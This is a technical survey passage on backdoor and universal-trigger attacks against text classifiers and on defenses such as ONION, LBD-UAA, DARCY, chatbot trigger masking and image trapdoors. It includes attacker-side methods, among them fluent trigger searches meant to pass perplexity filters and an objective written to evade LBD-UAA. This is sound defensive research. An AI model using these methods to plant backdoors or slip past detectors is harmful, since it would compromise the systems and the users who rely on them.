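ONION is a defense against planted backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding texts that contain a chosen word, such as "cf", to the training data with a wrong label, so that the classifier learns to give that label to texts containing the word. Across five such attacks, two types of classifier and three datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. It was less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", lowering that attack's success rate on the SST dataset by only 22 to 34 points.

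ONION does not use the classifier, so it works the same way whether an attacker planted the trigger or found it by search. But a trigger search usually produces several adjacent words, and each can keep ONION from removing the others. *BadPre* (2021) put two planted trigger words side by side and found that ONION removed only one of them from most texts. One remaining word is enough to activate a planted backdoor, but a universal trigger usually weakens with each word removed, so partial deletion still helps against it.

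### Tests on triggers found by search

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested a word-deletion filter on triggers they had found by search. Their classifiers use RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to fill in a blank. For a film review, the model completes a sentence like "It was a ___ movie", and the word it fills in determines the label. They searched for triggers on the original RoBERTa, not yet adapted to any task. The search found leftovers from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send", probably because RoBERTa's training text included badly cleaned pages.

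They filter the text using ONION, with a threshold of 0 and a larger version of GPT-2. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified texts that an attacker could flip with at least one of three triggers. Where there are two figures, the first is for general-purpose triggers and the second for triggers fitted to a position in the text.

| Dataset and trigger length | Searched, no filter | Searched, with filter | Random words, no filter |
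|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets, 3 words | 35.5 / 45.3 | 11.5 / 17.2 | 21.0 |
| Hateful tweets, 5 words | 44.3 / 51.1 | 19.5 / 17.9 | 29.2 |
| SST reviews, 3 words | 26.1 / 33.4 | 8.4 / 18.8 | 11.9 |
| SST reviews, 5 words | 57.8 / 62.6 | 17.3 / 14.4 | 33.0 |

In seven of the eight cases, searched triggers succeeded less often with the filter than random words did on an unfiltered classifier. The filter lowered accuracy on clean text by 5.0 points for the tweets and 2.5 points for the reviews. It did badly against backdoors that Xu and colleagues had planted themselves, which still succeeded 80% to 88% of the time. This may be partly because the attacker could try six planted words on each text but only three searched triggers.

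A similar filter did worse in a later test on the same kind of trigger. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, applied it to RoBERTa classifiers for the same two tasks. After filtering, the triggers still succeeded 28% to 42% of the time on reviews and 43% to 50% on tweets, while clean accuracy fell by about 10 and 16 points, respectively. Their triggers were stronger to begin with, succeeding 52% to 88% of the time without the filter, and Xu and Wang may have used a different threshold. The larger drop in clean accuracy is harder to reconcile with the earlier result.

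Both are fixed-trigger tests of the filter on these triggers, since the search took no account of it.

### What the filter does to ordinary text

A language model assigns low probability to rare words whether or not an attacker inserted them. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, ONION removes "Jagger" from a review of a film starring Mick Jagger. In another, it removes "soccer" from "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting." "Soccer" scores 86.90, and the inserted trigger "mb" in a different review scores 86.88, so any threshold that removes "mb" also removes "soccer". In reviews with a one-word trigger, ONION removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed were not triggers.

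Qi and colleagues conclude that these mistakes do little harm. ONION left 71% of clean reviews untouched, and the classifier labeled 90.3% of those correctly. Based on their figures, it labeled only 81.7% of the rest correctly, although reviews with rare words may be harder to classify even without the filter. The rows in their breakdown add up to an overall accuracy of 87.8%, but they report a total of 89.95%. If the rows are right, the filter lowered this classifier's accuracy by about three points instead of one.

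Slang and informal spelling probably cause similar mistakes, which would explain why filtering hurt performance more on tweets than on reviews in both tests on RoBERTa.

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) tested a simpler filter that rejects a whole text if its perplexity is too high. They measured how many real texts the filter rejects when its threshold is set to catch a given share of attacks. Their attack writes a separate string for each input, rather than using a universal trigger, so that a model judges two unrelated texts to be similar. Catching 90% of their gibberish strings meant rejecting at most about 5% of real texts, but catching 90% of their fluent strings meant rejecting between 14% and 95%, depending on the dataset.

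One of their variants passed the filter even though it wasn't fluent. Language models give low perplexity to repeated common words, so the attack filled part of each string with sequences like "to to to to", which a person would notice immediately. To catch 90% of these strings, the filter had to reject 16% to 77% of real texts.

Odd words are also harder to detect in long texts because perplexity is an average. In a 200-word text, the odd word from the earlier example would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 10.5, a change that ordinary variation between words could easily hide. This may help explain why ONION failed on long IMDB reviews in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023). ONION also has to run the language model once for every word, which took an average of 1.52 seconds per text in that study.

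### Searching for phrases instead of words

Attackers can try to evade these filters with a trigger that reads naturally. Song, Yu and colleagues generate such triggers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a list of numbers and reconstructs the text from it. They added a generator that turns random noise into such lists. After training on real sentences, the system turns most noise inputs into something like an English phrase.

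Their search changes the noise $n$ instead of swapping words. With $S(n)$ for the resulting trigger, each step is

$$n_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|n - n_0\| \le \epsilon} \Big[ n_t + \eta \, \nabla_{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(S(n_t) \oplus x),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The gradient points toward phrases that increase the classifier's loss. As in PGD, a projection $\Pi$ limits the search. It keeps the noise near its starting point $n_0$, because the phrases deteriorate when the noise moves too far. Song, Yu and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and picked the trigger with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss (the logarithm of the perplexity).

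They attacked a recurrent classifier of SST reviews and barred openly emotional words from the triggers, as Wallace and colleagues had done. The table compares the classifier's accuracy under their triggers with its accuracy under triggers of the same length from the original search.

| Reviews and trigger length | Natural trigger | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, none | | 89.0% | 89.0% |
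| Positive, 3 words | "but neither the" | 43.0% | 18.9% |
| Positive, 5 words | "a flat explosion empty over" | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| Positive, 8 words | "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative, none | | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Negative, 3 words | "combined energy efficiency" | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Negative, 5 words | "they can deeply restore our" | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| Negative, 8 words | "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" | 8.6% | 2.9% |

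When both triggers are three words long, the classifier gets more than twice as many reviews right under the natural trigger as under the original one. On negative reviews, an attacker can make up for this with a longer trigger, since eight natural words do about as much damage as three unnatural ones. On positive reviews, lengthening the natural trigger stops helping once accuracy has fallen to about 26%.

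Making triggers fluent weakens them much less on SNLI's sentence pairs. Placing "He was jailed" in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to 0.06%, and every natural trigger cut accuracy on neutral pairs to 3.3% or less. Both methods were less effective on contradiction pairs, where eight-word triggers left accuracy at 26.8% with the natural method and 23.0% with the original.

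### How natural the triggers are

Choosing triggers by their GPT-2 loss barely weakened the attack. For the eight-word triggers on SST, it reduced perplexity from roughly 7,000 to between 770 and 940, while accuracy under attack rose by less than one point. Among the 256 candidates for one of these attacks, fluency and strength were almost uncorrelated. The chosen triggers still had a higher GPT-2 loss than the reviews, but on SNLI the natural triggers had a lower loss than the original sentences.

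The grammar results are weaker evidence than they look because they come from so few words. On SST, each method's six triggers contain 32 words in total. One online grammar checker reported errors in 12.5% of the natural triggers' words and 15.6% of the original triggers' words, a difference of one error. A second checker reported 21.9% and 28.1%, a difference of two errors. On SNLI, with 48 words per method, the first checker found one error in the natural triggers and two in the original triggers, and the second found four and ten.

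Human judges saw a clearer difference. Shown a natural and an original trigger side by side, they judged the natural one more natural 78% of the time and the original 11%, and were otherwise unsure. With a normal text attached to each trigger, the figures were 61% and 22%. Judges who rated single texts called 44% of the natural attacks, 23% of the original attacks and 83% of real texts natural, so a careful reader would still be suspicious of about half of the natural attacks.

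Song, Yu and colleagues did not run a filter on their triggers, but the earlier example shows why word deletion has trouble with phrases. Suppose the attacker adds a two-word phrase to the four-word sentence. The first word has a probability of 0.00001, but the second has a probability of 0.5 because it follows naturally from the first. The perplexity is about 35. Deleting either word leaves the other with a probability of 0.00001, which raises the perplexity to 63. Both trigger words therefore score −28, and ONION keeps them. A threshold low enough to remove them would also remove the four ordinary words, which score −10.

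### Adding a fluency term to the word search

An attacker can also keep the original word-by-word search and change its objective. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this before the retraining experiments described above. They restricted triggers to common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and subtracted a penalty for perplexity from the score that the search maximizes:

$$\text{score} = \text{classifier loss} - 0.00005 \cdot \text{PPL} + 5$$

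The best constrained trigger for flipping negative reviews to positive cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 12% (52 of 428 reviews), while the unconstrained trigger cut it to 9% (40 reviews). For flipping positive reviews to negative, the constrained trigger was stronger, cutting accuracy to 4% compared with 9% for the unconstrained one. Constraints cannot make the best possible trigger stronger, so that result must be due to chance or to differences in how thoroughly the two searches ran.

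These small losses in attack effectiveness are weak evidence about fluent triggers in general, because the triggers are openly emotional, such as "wondrously radiant vitality" and "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Even the plain string "bad bad bad", found without any search, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. Song, Yu and colleagues barred such words and found a much larger loss.

The perplexity penalty is also weak. Reducing a trigger's perplexity from 1,000 to 100 improves the score by only 0.045, while the classifier loss ranges from 0 to about 5. The penalty rules out extreme gibberish, with perplexities in the tens of thousands, but otherwise readability depends on the part-of-speech patterns. Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test whether their triggers pass a filter.

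Xu and Wang did run that test. Their search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(S) - \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{i=2}^{K} P(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the trigger misleads the model, $K$ is the trigger's length and $\alpha$ sets the weight of fluency. The second term rewards trigger words that follow naturally from each other, which is what defeats word deletion in the example above. It ignores the surrounding text, since a universal trigger has to fit in front of or behind any text. The results are only partly readable, such as "Related Articles Sega Console Controller".

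The filter reduced the success of the more natural triggers by less than that of the original ones in all six comparisons, though the difference was sometimes below one percentage point. The difference was largest for seven-word triggers on film reviews, where filtering cut the original trigger's success by 49 points, to 39%, but left that of the more natural triggers almost unchanged at 63%. Xu and Wang oddly describe this case as the one exception to their triggers' advantage. Filtering even increased the success of some triggers, by up to 17 points, probably because it also deleted words that the classifier needed.

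Making triggers fluent did not seem to weaken them against these classifiers. On each of six datasets, Xu and Wang found a value of $\alpha$ at which their triggers outperformed those from the original search. But they tried several values and report the best, which gave the natural triggers more chances to succeed.

Another method is to have a language model write a full sentence around the trigger words. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020) uses GPT-2 to do this in attacks on systems that check claims against evidence. Because each sentence is new, the attacker can't reuse one fixed string, but no longer has to insert a phrase unrelated to its surroundings. Requiring an attack to preserve meaning weakens it more than requiring fluency alone. In related fact-checking experiments, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022)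 found that triggers became harder to find and less effective when they also had to keep a claim's meaning close to the original.

Perplexity filters have had similar trouble with current language models. *TrapVLA* (2026) tested ONION on fluent triggers planted in models that control robots. The standard threshold missed nearly all of them, and a strict one caught just over half but altered almost every harmless instruction. The attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) gets past ONION with a trigger that is one long string without spaces, which leaves no separate words to delete. Researchers still propose perplexity as a low-compute first check, as *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) does for prompts that a language-model service stores and reuses.

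## Detecting a trigger by its effect on the classifier

A fluent trigger can pass a perplexity filter, but it still has to change the classifier's prediction. Several detectors look for signs of this change in the classifier's response to a text. They leave the classifier unchanged, so the harm to ordinary users comes from false alarms.

### Detectors built for other attacks

Le and colleagues tested four existing detectors on triggers found by the original search, which is not designed to evade detectors. The table shows each detector's AUC in percent, averaged over the SJ, MR, SST and AG News datasets. Random scoring would give 50%.

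| What the detector measures | Recurrent | Convolutional | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 44 | 80 | 30 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 52 | 72 | 54 |
| Drift in sentence meaning | 67 | 64 | 56 |
| Misspellings | 54 | 56 | 52 |

The first detector flags texts on which the classifier is unsure. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

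The detector assumes that a manipulated input is unlike anything in the training data and therefore leaves the classifier uncertain. But the trigger search raises the probability of the target label as far as it can, which lowers the entropy. With two labels, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67 and a 99/1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) describes this side effect for attacks on images. It would explain why BERT was usually more certain about a triggered text than about a harmless one, which put its AUC far below 50%.

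Smith and Gal recommend a different measure, mutual information. It compares many versions of the network, each with random parts switched off, and subtracts their average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

$$I = H\big[p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \omega)\big]$$

where $\omega$ stands for the weights of one version. The result is high only when the versions disagree. On a genuinely mixed film review, every version might predict 50/50, which gives high entropy but no mutual information, so this measure avoids one kind of false alarm. It would not help against a trigger that makes the classifier confident, however. The second term is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the entropy.

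Uncertainty is a better sign of a trigger in convolutional classifiers, possibly because they keep the strongest response of each filter. Strong evidence from the original review can then remain alongside the evidence from the trigger, and the conflict would make the prediction less certain.

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius of a circle on a plane takes in about four times as many evenly spread points, while doubling the radius of a ball in three-dimensional space takes in eight times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the dimension around an input $x$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbors:

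$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

Ma and colleagues calculate local intrinsic dimensionality in several layers of the network and train a small classifier on the results. Manipulated images had higher values than normal ones, which they attribute to the attacker's freedom to change every pixel. A trigger adds the same few words to every text, which leaves the attacker much less freedom, so there is less reason to expect a high value. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found the measure ineffective even for images when the attacker had built them using a different network.

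The other two detectors examine only the text. One removes the first few words and measures how far the meaning shifts, using a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. It did best on AG News with a recurrent classifier, where it caught 86.9% of triggered texts but also flagged 29.6% of harmless ones. Removing the opening words of an ordinary text also shifts its meaning, and the test would miss a trigger at the end.

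The misspelling detector comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). Its network reads each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered set of the letters between, then predicts the intended word. A one-character attack cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and correcting the spelling before classification raised it back to 75%. However, most trigger words are spelled correctly, so the recognizer has nothing to correct.

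### Training a detector on the defender's own attacks

Le and colleagues also tested a detector designed for triggers, which they call SelfATK, for "self attack". The defender runs the trigger search against the classifier several times and trains a separate network to distinguish texts containing the resulting triggers from ordinary texts. Adversarial training starts with the same search but uses the triggers to retrain the classifier.

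The table shows the TPR and FPR, in percent, on triggers from the original search.

| Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SJ | 98.9 / 1.9 | 97.1 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 6.2 |
| MR | 93.9 / 0.8 | 94.1 / 0.1 | 87.5 / 4.0 |
| AG News | 89.5 / 4.3 | 90.4 / 3.9 | 99.6 / 0.1 |
| SST | 37.1 / 2.9 | 67.8 / 0.2 | 65.7 / 1.6 |

SelfATK is far better than the general detectors, except on SST. Le and colleagues explain that SST contains many more artifacts, meaning accidental associations between words and labels that a trigger can exploit, and that a few searches may not find them all. Retraining on found triggers has the same weakness. If the explanation is right, more searches should raise the TPR on SST, but Le and colleagues don't report trying this.

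The FPR on SST is low, so a lower threshold might also catch more triggers. But the reported AUC of 67.1% for the recurrent classifier again seems to come from yes-or-no verdicts, so it doesn't show how other thresholds would perform. A small change to the attacker's search lowered SelfATK's TPR for every recurrent and convolutional classifier.

### Removing one word at a time

A more direct test is to remove each word in turn and measure how the classifier's output changes. ONION runs a similar test with a language model, but a detector that queries the classifier can find a word that reads naturally and still has a suspicious influence on the label.

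Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, developed this test for attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. They use the classifier's logits, the raw scores $z$ that its final step converts into probabilities. With $y^*$ for the label of the full text and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without word $i$, each word gets the score

$$\text{WDR}_i = z_{y^*}(x_{\setminus i}) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

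A negative score means that removing the word flips the label. In one example, an attack changes "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a scathing film review, and the classifier labels the result positive. Without "tough", the logits are −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the word's score is the difference, −3.64. In the original review, even "worst" has a score of 3.43, because the other words are enough to keep the label negative.

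Mosca and colleagues sort a text's scores and pass them to a small classifier built from decision trees. On long IMDB reviews, the classifier caught 95.2% of the attacked texts and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the originals. Its F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 92 on these reviews to 74 on short film reviews. In a short review, one or two ordinary words may decide the label just as an attacker's words do.

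Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information*, adapted the idea to universal triggers. The paper is in Chinese and calls the method LBD-UAA, for "loss-based detect universal adversarial attack". It needs no second network:

1. Split the text into tokens and look up their embeddings.
2. Remove one token and run the classifier on the rest.
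3. Calculate the loss, and record it next to the removed token.
4. Repeat for every token in the text.
5. Subtract the smallest loss from the largest, and flag the text if the gap exceeds 1.2.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the trigger "ransacked sorriest garbage" placed before a positive film review. The table gives the losses they report, with the implied probability $e^{-\ell}$ for each loss $\ell$ in the last column.

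| Removed word | Loss | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| ransacked | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| garbage | 3.49 | 3.1% |
| sorriest | 3.68 | 2.5% |
| Lovely | 4.99 | 0.7% |
| by | 7.05 | 0.09% |
| Accorsi | 7.53 | 0.05% |

The three trigger words have the three lowest losses. The gap is at least 7.53 − 1.86 = 5.67, so the detector flags the text.

### Which label the loss refers to

Chen and colleagues don't state which label they used to calculate the losses in the example. Their formula also has a gradient sign in front of the loss, although the listed values look like ordinary losses. If they are, they are consistent with using the correct label, "positive", because the trigger makes that label very improbable and removing a trigger word makes it more probable. But a detector in real use does not know the correct label. If it did, it could just check whether the classifier was wrong.

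A defender could use the loss for the label the classifier predicts. In the example, that label is "negative", and its loss would range only from about 0.0005 to 0.17. The gap would be far below 1.2, so the detector would miss the trigger.

With two labels, the defender could instead use the loss for the label that the classifier rejects. This works in the example but could cause many false alarms. Suppose a classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 99.9% on a harmless review, and removing one word lowers this to 99%. The probability of the rejected label rises from 0.1% to 1%, so its loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6. The gap of 2.3 would raise an alarm even though the classifier strongly favors the same label both times.

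This inference is based on one example. If the experiments used correct labels, the results below are better than a defender could achieve with the same threshold.

### What LBD-UAA detects

Chen and colleagues tested LBD-UAA on a recurrent classifier with three-word triggers from the original search. They used SST-2 (the two-label version of SST), MR, AG News and Yelp, a collection of longer business reviews. Half of the test texts contained a trigger that had fooled the classifier, and the rest were harmless texts that the classifier had labeled correctly. Harmless texts that the classifier mislabels may be harder for the detector, but the test left them out. They make up about a quarter of ordinary reviews on MR, where the classifier is only 73.5% accurate.

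When they compare LBD-UAA with other detectors, they report these TPRs and FPRs:

- SST-2: 99.5% and 28.6%
- MR: 96.2% and 16.8%
- AG News: 99.6% and 6.8%

These figures do not seem to come from the recommended threshold of 1.2. Elsewhere in the paper, the average TPR at that threshold is 97.4% for SST-2 and 97.2% for AG News. The higher TPRs match the results for a threshold of 0.8. For MR, the results are 98.6% for one label and only 73.4% for the other, an average of 86.0%.

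Because half of the test texts were harmless, the FPR at the recommended threshold follows from the TPR and the precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

This gives about 25% for SST-2, 6% for MR and 4% for AG News. The recommended threshold therefore causes fewer false alarms than the comparison suggests, but misses more triggers. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best F1 score on test data from SST-2 and AG News, so it may do somewhat worse on new texts.

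Even at these lower rates, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if only one text in 100 carried a trigger. False alarms are most common on short texts, as they were for Mosca and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues added a second criterion for SST-2 and MR. They averaged the smallest loss from each text in the dataset and used the result as an additional limit. This cut false alarms by about half without a marked drop in the TPR. (The paper's English abstract says "to 50%", apparently a translation error.) Halving the rates in the comparison would still leave false-alarm rates of about 14% on SST-2 and 8% on MR.

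LBD-UAA also works against some attacks that alter each text separately. On AG News, it caught 87% to 91% of texts altered by three versions of TextBugger and 94% of those altered by an attack that substitutes synonyms, with a false positive rate of about 6%. This makes sense because those attacks also rely on a few influential words.

### The comparison with DARCY

Chen and colleagues conclude that LBD-UAA performs better overall than DARCY, which plants trapdoors in the classifier. Their figures for DARCY and the general detectors are identical to those of Le and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of running the detectors on their own triggers. The figures for prediction uncertainty, local intrinsic dimensionality and meaning drift come from the original trigger search, but those for DARCY come from a harder test, in which the attacker modified the search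 to avoid trapdoors.

The next table adds DARCY's results on the original search, the attack Chen and colleagues also used for LBD-UAA. Each cell shows the TPR and FPR in percent. All DARCY figures are for a recurrent classifier with five trapdoors per label.

| Dataset | LBD-UAA, original search | DARCY as Chen and colleagues report it | DARCY, original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 99.5 / 28.6 | 89.4 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 0.8 |
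| MR | 96.2 / 16.8 | 87.6 / 2.9 | 99.5 / 1.0 |
| AG News | 99.6 / 6.8 | 99.8 / 9.3 | 99.8 / 6.8 |

Against the same attack, DARCY does better on both sets of film reviews and practically the same on AG News. The difference in false alarms on SST is especially large, with 0.8% for DARCY and 28.6% for LBD-UAA. The two teams used different recurrent networks, embeddings and triggers, so the comparison is still rough, but the table does not support the claim that LBD-UAA detects triggers better.

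A defender can add LBD-UAA to an existing classifier without retraining it, but the method has to run the classifier once for every word of every incoming text. Mosca and colleagues note the same drawback for their detector.

### Triggers that do not depend on any one word

Chen and colleagues tested only triggers from a search that did not account for the detector. Mosca and colleagues didn't run an adaptive attack either, but they planned to, and they warned that defenses like theirs could lead to attacks that do not rely on a few words. How well such an attack would work against LBD-UAA can only be inferred.

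An attacker could build a trigger from redundant words, each strong enough to flip the label alone. Such a trigger might well keep its effect after losing one word. For some classifiers, these words are easy to find. On SNLI's entailment pairs, Wallace and colleagues found that "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship" each cut ESIM's accuracy from 89.5% to less than 2%.

Redundant trigger words would defeat a detector that only checks whether the label flips, but LBD-UAA can still catch them. In the invented classifier that adds up one weight per word, suppose a favorable review totals +3 and each of three trigger words weighs −5, bringing the total to −12. Removing one trigger word raises the total to −7, so the label stays wrong. But if the classifier converts totals into probabilities in the usual way, the loss for the correct label falls from about 12 to about 7, and LBD-UAA would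 flag this gap of 5.

A trigger can escape detection only if its words' effects overlap instead of adding up. This can happen in a convolutional network when three words all activate the same filter equally, because removing one leaves the filter's strongest response unchanged. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes this problem, called saturation, for methods that explain a network's output by removing parts of its input. In its example, the output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

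An attacker could search for such triggers by penalizing large gaps:

$$\min_S \sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \Big[ -\log f(S \oplus x_i)_L + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(S \oplus x_i) - 1.2\big) \Big]$$

where $d$ is the gap between the largest and smallest loss. To save computation, the attacker could estimate $d$ by removing only the trigger words. For a three-word trigger, this takes four runs of the classifier per text instead of one.

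A weaker trigger might also escape. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 30%. If a trigger lowers the correct label's probability only to 35%, a classifier with two labels is still wrong, but its loss is about 1.05, so removing trigger words can't lower the loss by more than that. Chen and colleagues suggest that some triggers already escape this way, by leaving texts close to the boundary between labels. But an attacker cannot easily arrange this for every text, because the same trigger affects each one differently.

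The defender could respond by removing several words at once. For a 40-word text, removing each possible pair in turn takes 780 runs of the classifier, and removing each set of three takes 9,880. Removing only three neighboring words at a time takes 38 runs and would work against triggers whose words are next to each other, but an attacker could try to spread the words through the text.

### Masking the words responsible

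Detectors that work word by word also suggest where the trigger is, so a defender might remove it instead of rejecting the text. Chen and colleagues leave removal to future work. Their example suggests that removing one word would not be enough, since the correct label's probability is still only 15.6% without "ransacked".

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, built such a defense for chatbots. In their attacks, a trigger in the user's message provokes a toxic reply. The defense has these steps:

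1. Check the chatbot's reply with a toxicity classifier before sending it.
2. If the reply is toxic, find the word in it that contributed most to that verdict.
3. Find the word in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot's choice of that toxic word.
4. Mask the user's word, generate a new reply, and check again.
5. Mask further words until the reply passes.

In tests on conversations with DialoGPT, a dialogue model, the defense prevented every toxic reply, according to the toxicity classifier it uses. Masking one word was enough for all but one of the attacks. For the remaining attack, which adds a fluency term to the search of Wallace and colleagues, masking one word was enough in almost 90% of cases, and the rest required masking up to three.

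The defense did better than masking the exact trigger words, which a real defender would not know. In the most natural-sounding attacks, the search supplies only one word and a dialogue model writes the rest of the message. The added words can be more toxic than the trigger and influence the reply more.

The defense's score is perfect partly because it keeps masking words until the reply passes the same classifier used to score it. In a separate test on GPT-2 with prompts that tend to produce toxic text, one round of masking reduced toxic output by 81% according to that classifier, but by only 31% and 23% according to two others. Against attacks the researchers wrote by hand, one round reduced toxic replies by 70%.

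A toxic reply starts this process by showing that something has gone wrong. Text classifiers have no such signal, because a wrong "negative" label looks the same as a correct one. They would first need a reliable detector to decide when to start and stop masking. Mehrabi and colleagues also expect their method to fail in subtler cases, where no single word makes a sentence toxic.

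## Trapdoors in image classifiers and the attacks that broke them

The detectors described so far look for whatever traces an attack leaves. A defender who controls training can instead choose the trace in advance. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers by planting trapdoors for the attacker's search to find. DARCY later adapted the idea to text. The attacks in the 2019 tests alter each image separately, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier give it a target label.

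### Planting a trapdoor and recording its signature

For images, a trapdoor is a faint pattern. Shan and colleagues used a 6×6-pixel square of random noise to protect a single label. To protect every label, they gave each one its own set of five 3×3-pixel squares scattered across the image. They blended the pattern into the image, usually at 10% strength. The defense has three steps.

1. Train the classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels and on images containing the trapdoor $\Delta$ with the protected label $L$:

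$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ -\log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i} \; - \; \lambda \log f_\theta(x_i + \Delta)_{L} \Big]$$

2. Record the trapdoor's signature, which is the average activation it causes. With $h(x)$ for the activations in the layer just before the final probabilities, the signature is $S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\,[h(x+\Delta)]$.

3. When the classifier gives a new image the label $L$, compare the image's activations with the signature, and flag the image if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold:

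$$\cos\big(h(x), S_\Delta\big) = \frac{h(x)\cdot S_\Delta}{\|h(x)\|\,\|S_\Delta\|}$$

The first step has almost the same objective as adversarial training, except that it trains the classifier to respond to the pattern instead of resisting it. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains a classifier in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The defender sets the threshold by measuring the similarity for clean images and choosing an acceptable false positive rate.

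In an invented example, the layer has three neurons. The first responds to the features of a stop sign, the second to those of a speed-limit sign, and the third to the trapdoor for "stop sign". The classifier outputs "stop sign" if the sum of the first and third activations exceeds the second. Images of speed-limit signs with the trapdoor produce average activations of (0, 2, 6), which is the trapdoor's signature.

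| Image | Activations | Label | Similarity to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | (6, 1, 0) | Stop sign | 0.05 |
| Ordinary speed-limit sign | (0, 6, 0) | Speed limit | 0.32 |
| Speed-limit sign, altered by an attack that uses the trapdoor | (1, 2, 5) | Stop sign | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the altered image from the other two.

### Why the attacker's search ends at the trapdoor

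An attacker looks for a small change to an image that lowers the loss for the target label. In an ordinary classifier, the attacker has to find a natural weakness near that image. A trapdoor adds a shortcut near every image, because the classifier has learned to react to the trapdoor's pattern whatever else the image shows. Shan and colleagues picture this as a wide new dip in the loss. A search that moves downhill is likely to stop in this dip.

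An attacker's image can activate the same neurons as the pattern without containing it. Blending in the pattern at 10% strength can change a pixel by up to about 25 of its 255 brightness levels, while four of the six attacks tested could change each pixel by at most 8. The detector therefore compares activations instead of looking for the squares.

Shan and colleagues also give a formal argument, which assumes that the trapdoor works on any image with probability at least $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is small. Under their first theorem, an attack also succeeds with probability at least $1-\mu$ if the altered image produces nearly the same activations as the original image with the trapdoor added. The second theorem covers an attacker whose images come from a different distribution than those used to plant the trapdoor. If the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$ between the two distributions,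 the guarantee weakens to $1-(\mu+\rho)$.

The detector depends on the converse, that successful attacks have activations similar to the trapdoor's. The theorems do not establish this. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments instead.

### Detection rates and the defenders' own attacks

They tested the defense on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces from YouTube videos. They used six standard attacks, none adapted to the defense, to try to make the classifier output each target label. Most of the attacks follow gradients, but one takes small random steps and records which ones help. The table shows the share of altered images detected at an FPR of 5% when every label had a trapdoor, as a range over the six attacks. It also compares the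 defense's lowest AUC for any attack with that of local intrinsic dimensionality, the neighbor-counting detector of Ma and colleagues.

| Dataset | Labels | Detected at 5% FPR | Lowest AUC, trapdoors | Lowest AUC, dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.2–100% | 99% | 96% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.6–98.3% | 98% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.0–100% | 97% | 88% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 94.0–100% | 97% | 87% |

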